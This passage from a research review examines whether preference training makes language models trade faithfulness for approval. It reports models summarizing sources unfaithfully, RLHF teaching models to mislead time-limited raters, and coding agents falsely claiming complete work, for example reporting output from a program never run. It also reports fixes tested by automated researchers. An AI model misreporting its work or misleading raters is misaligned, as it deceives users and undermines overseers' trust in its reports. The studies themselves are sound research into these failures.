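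Telling a model to be informative or kind shifted these weights in the expected direction, and more sharply than the same instruction did in people. Models with a reasoning mode gave more weight to information. Murthy and colleagues also tracked the weights as small open models went through preference training, across eight combinations of base model, feedback data and training method. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training, and the base model seemed to matter more than the feedback data or the method.

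These weights describe how a model chooses between the goals, but they are not evidence that it has to choose, because the formula assumes that the goals compete for weight. The fixed list of phrases also rules out a longer reply that gives the true opinion kindly, such as one that names the fault in the cake and explains how to fix it.

### Summaries that change their source

Preference training can also change how models report a document, where being faithful means matching the source, whether or not the source is true. Zahraei and colleagues found that models summarize a document less faithfully when they reject its claim than when they accept it. The documents in each pair differed only in the claim, so the gap in the rate of faithful summaries can be attributed to the claim. When the prompt only asked for a summary, this gap ranged from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points across the models.

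For some open models, the researchers could test versions saved at successive stages of training. The table compares the gap after each model learned to imitate good answers with the gap after direct preference optimization.

| Model | Gap after imitation (points) | Gap after preference training (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 6.3 | 26.1 |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 4.2 | 31.2 |
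| OLMo 3, 7 billion parameters | 5.0 | 11.3 |

On documents about safety-related subjects, the larger Tulu model was faithful to 90.9% of the conflicting claims before preference training and 36.3% afterwards. The errors also became harder to notice, as the share of summaries that reversed the claim without any indication rose from 6.2% to 46.9%.

The gap was also wider in larger models. For Llama 3.1, it was 7.2 points with 8 billion parameters and 26.1 points with 70 billion. Zahraei and colleagues think larger models hold stronger beliefs and are better at detecting a conflict. A model that knows more can therefore be less faithful to a mistaken source because it is more faithful to the truth.

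These results trace the problem to training, but they don't show that approval requires unfaithful summaries. The researchers scored replies with Tulu 3's reward model, which gave the faithful reply the higher score in 97.4% of pairs on subjective topics and 78.6% on safety-related ones. This is only weak evidence, because a second way of pairing the replies gave conflicting results, but it suggests that faithful summaries often get the higher reward and that their advantage is smaller on the subjects where models are least faithful.

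Zahraei and colleagues suspect that the preference data treat a faithful summary of a harmful claim as a harmful reply. They tested this in two ways on models they trained.

- Removing the safety data from training narrowed the overall gap only from 21.8 to 20.2 points, though faithfulness on safety-related documents improved by 7.5 points. The average score on safety tests fell from 80.1 to 48.4.
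- Keeping the preference stage but marking faithful summaries of conflicting claims as the preferred replies cut the gap from 21.6 to 10.7 points.

Relabeling the pairs therefore narrowed the gap much more than removing the safety data did. The relabeled model improves on both goals only if it is also as safe and well liked as before.

Another experiment suggests that models often have the information for a faithful summary but don't use it. Zahraei and colleagues found a direction in the activations of Gemma 3 27B that separates conflicting from accepted claims. Adjusting the activations along that direction raised the share of faithful summaries from 76% to 93%.

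A model can also report a claim accurately and add a separate note that it is false. The study counts this as faithful, and the note also warns readers, so one reply can serve both goals unless raters dislike such notes. Instructing models to report the source without adding any opinion made most of them more faithful but made five of the fifteen less faithful. One of those five, Gemma 3 12B, had often used such notes, which the instruction forbade.

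Models may reverse claims less often in real documents than in the artificial ones. On 328 real posts containing health misinformation, seven models gave unfaithful summaries 37% to 46% of the time when asked only to summarize. But they mostly softened the claims, and only 2 of 4,592 responses reversed one.

### Human approval of wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment that measured both human approval and correctness, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models of the time to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, using rewards meant to imitate human judgement. People then had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage and ten minutes to judge each program.

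Approval rose by 6.0 or 9.4 points on the passage questions, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points on the programs, while correctness barely changed. On the passage questions, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% with a reward model built for the task and from 47% to 70% with a general one. On the programs, it rose by 18 points. The programming reward was based on whether a program passed two simple tests, because the student judges mostly wrote simple tests themselves. After training, the model wrote some faulty programs that passed all of the judges' tests and were harder to read.

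Later work casts serious doubt on the results for passage questions. In ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report that the training code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The system could rarely work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't check it because it saw the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage. Correctness therefore had little room to rise, so its staying flat doesn't show that approval came at its expense.

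They repeated the experiment with the general reward model, a newer language model, step-by-step reasoning and the full passages. This time, optimizing the reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the evidence.

They didn't repeat the human ratings, so people might still accept a larger share of the wrong answers that remain. They also didn't rerun the programming experiment. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the post on the forum LessWrong, says that cut-off text affected about a third of the programming problems, but that it would be somewhat surprising if such flaws explained most of that result.

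Wen and colleagues reply in the same post that shortened inputs are common when computing power is limited. They deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model, because people with little time can't check a long text either. This setup is a realistic case of a rater who sees less than the system. But the system also lacked the evidence for most of the passage questions, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a system knows the answer and its rater doesn't.

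### False reports by agents

Researchers can check whether an agent's report on its own work is faithful to the evidence by comparing it with the record of what the agent did. Smyth and colleagues gave agents tasks that required them to read a set of files. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one required file completely unread. Between 59% and 96% of these incomplete runs had misleading reports, depending on the model. Some reports claimed a complete review, and others didn't mention the unread files.

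In runs where the agent overclaimed, it was also more likely to miss defects that the researchers had planted in the files. An agent that read every file could have found more defects and truthfully reported a complete review. These agents therefore didn't have to trade good work for honest reports, although reading more files takes more time and computation.

False reports tend to overstate success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build and improve other agents, compared the agents' final reports with the records and found nine reports that the records contradicted. All nine claimed the task was complete, while none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure was contradicted. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its final program produced the required output in both test cases, but it had never run that version. In a separate set of tasks where agents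 edited existing agents, the delivered agent made at least one contradicted claim about its own work in 13 of 33 runs.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* found the same tendency in 339 false or unsupported claims that coding agents had admitted after users challenged them. Of these claims, 69.3% overstated the success of a task. The rest misreported what the agent had observed, cited the wrong evidence or gave faulty technical explanations. Because the sample includes only claims that were challenged and admitted, it doesn't show how common false reports are. Users may also be more likely to challenge a claim of success than a technical explanation.

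One would expect errors in this direction if training rewards work that looks finished. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* cites evidence that language models acting as judges can take confident closing language as a sign of completion. But an agent could make the same errors because it has lost track of a long task. Admissions of failure are also harder to contradict because they usually claim less. To find the cause, researchers would have to train otherwise identical agents while varying the reward or what the rater sees.

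Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5.1 suggest that false reports can become rarer from one model to the next. But those tests measured only faithfulness, so they can't show whether users' approval rose or fell at the same time.

### Improvements on several measures

Among open models that Hackenburg and colleagues had given the same chat training, a tenfold increase in training computation added about 1.8 points of persuasion, and the larger models were also more accurate. The smaller models therefore had not reached a point where more persuasion required less accuracy. This is evidence against a tight conflict between approval and faithfulness in existing models.

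Companies' own training can outweigh the benefits of size. GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate about 13 percentage points more often than those of GPT-3.5, a much smaller model released more than two years earlier. Changes in training can make a newer model worse on one measure or better on both, so neither result is good evidence about whether a frontier exists.

More direct evidence comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of failure in small open models. Four of these are failures of faithfulness in the senses used here:

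- agreeing with a user's false belief (sycophancy)
- stating something that the model itself believes to be false (deception)
- making claims that a given source doesn't support
- answering confidently without signaling what the model doesn't know

For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed methods, trained a model for about half an hour per attempt and saw its scores on three to five tests. They couldn't see the questions in those tests or copy answers from a stronger model. For sycophancy, nearly all their methods trained the model on non-sycophantic answers it had written itself.

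For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also improved the results on a further test that the agents didn't know about. The chosen methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. But the improvements were partial. In side experiments on sycophancy, the full system closed 23% and 29% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. Scores on the tests that the agents could optimize are also somewhat inflated, because the best of about 150 attempts will have benefited from some luck.

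Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly lowered scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics or instruction following. Following instructions is part of being helpful, so this check is some evidence that the models stayed useful. But a method failed only if the new score was lower than the old one and their margins of error didn't overlap, so methods that caused small losses could have passed.

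Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, under stricter conditions. A method had to reduce the ten failures together without making any of them significantly worse or making the model refuse more harmless requests. After about 60 hours, the best method, which used only about 2,400 training examples, reached an alignment score of 65% in automated audits, compared with 72% for the released model. Several kinds of faithfulness can therefore improve together without an increase in refusals of harmless requests.

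These checks didn't measure user approval. A model that no longer agrees with false beliefs may get lower ratings from users who hold them, even if its knowledge and ability to follow instructions haven't declined. To measure that loss, the researchers would have to ask people whether they prefer replies from the original or the retrained model, and report the results separately for prompts where the user is wrong.
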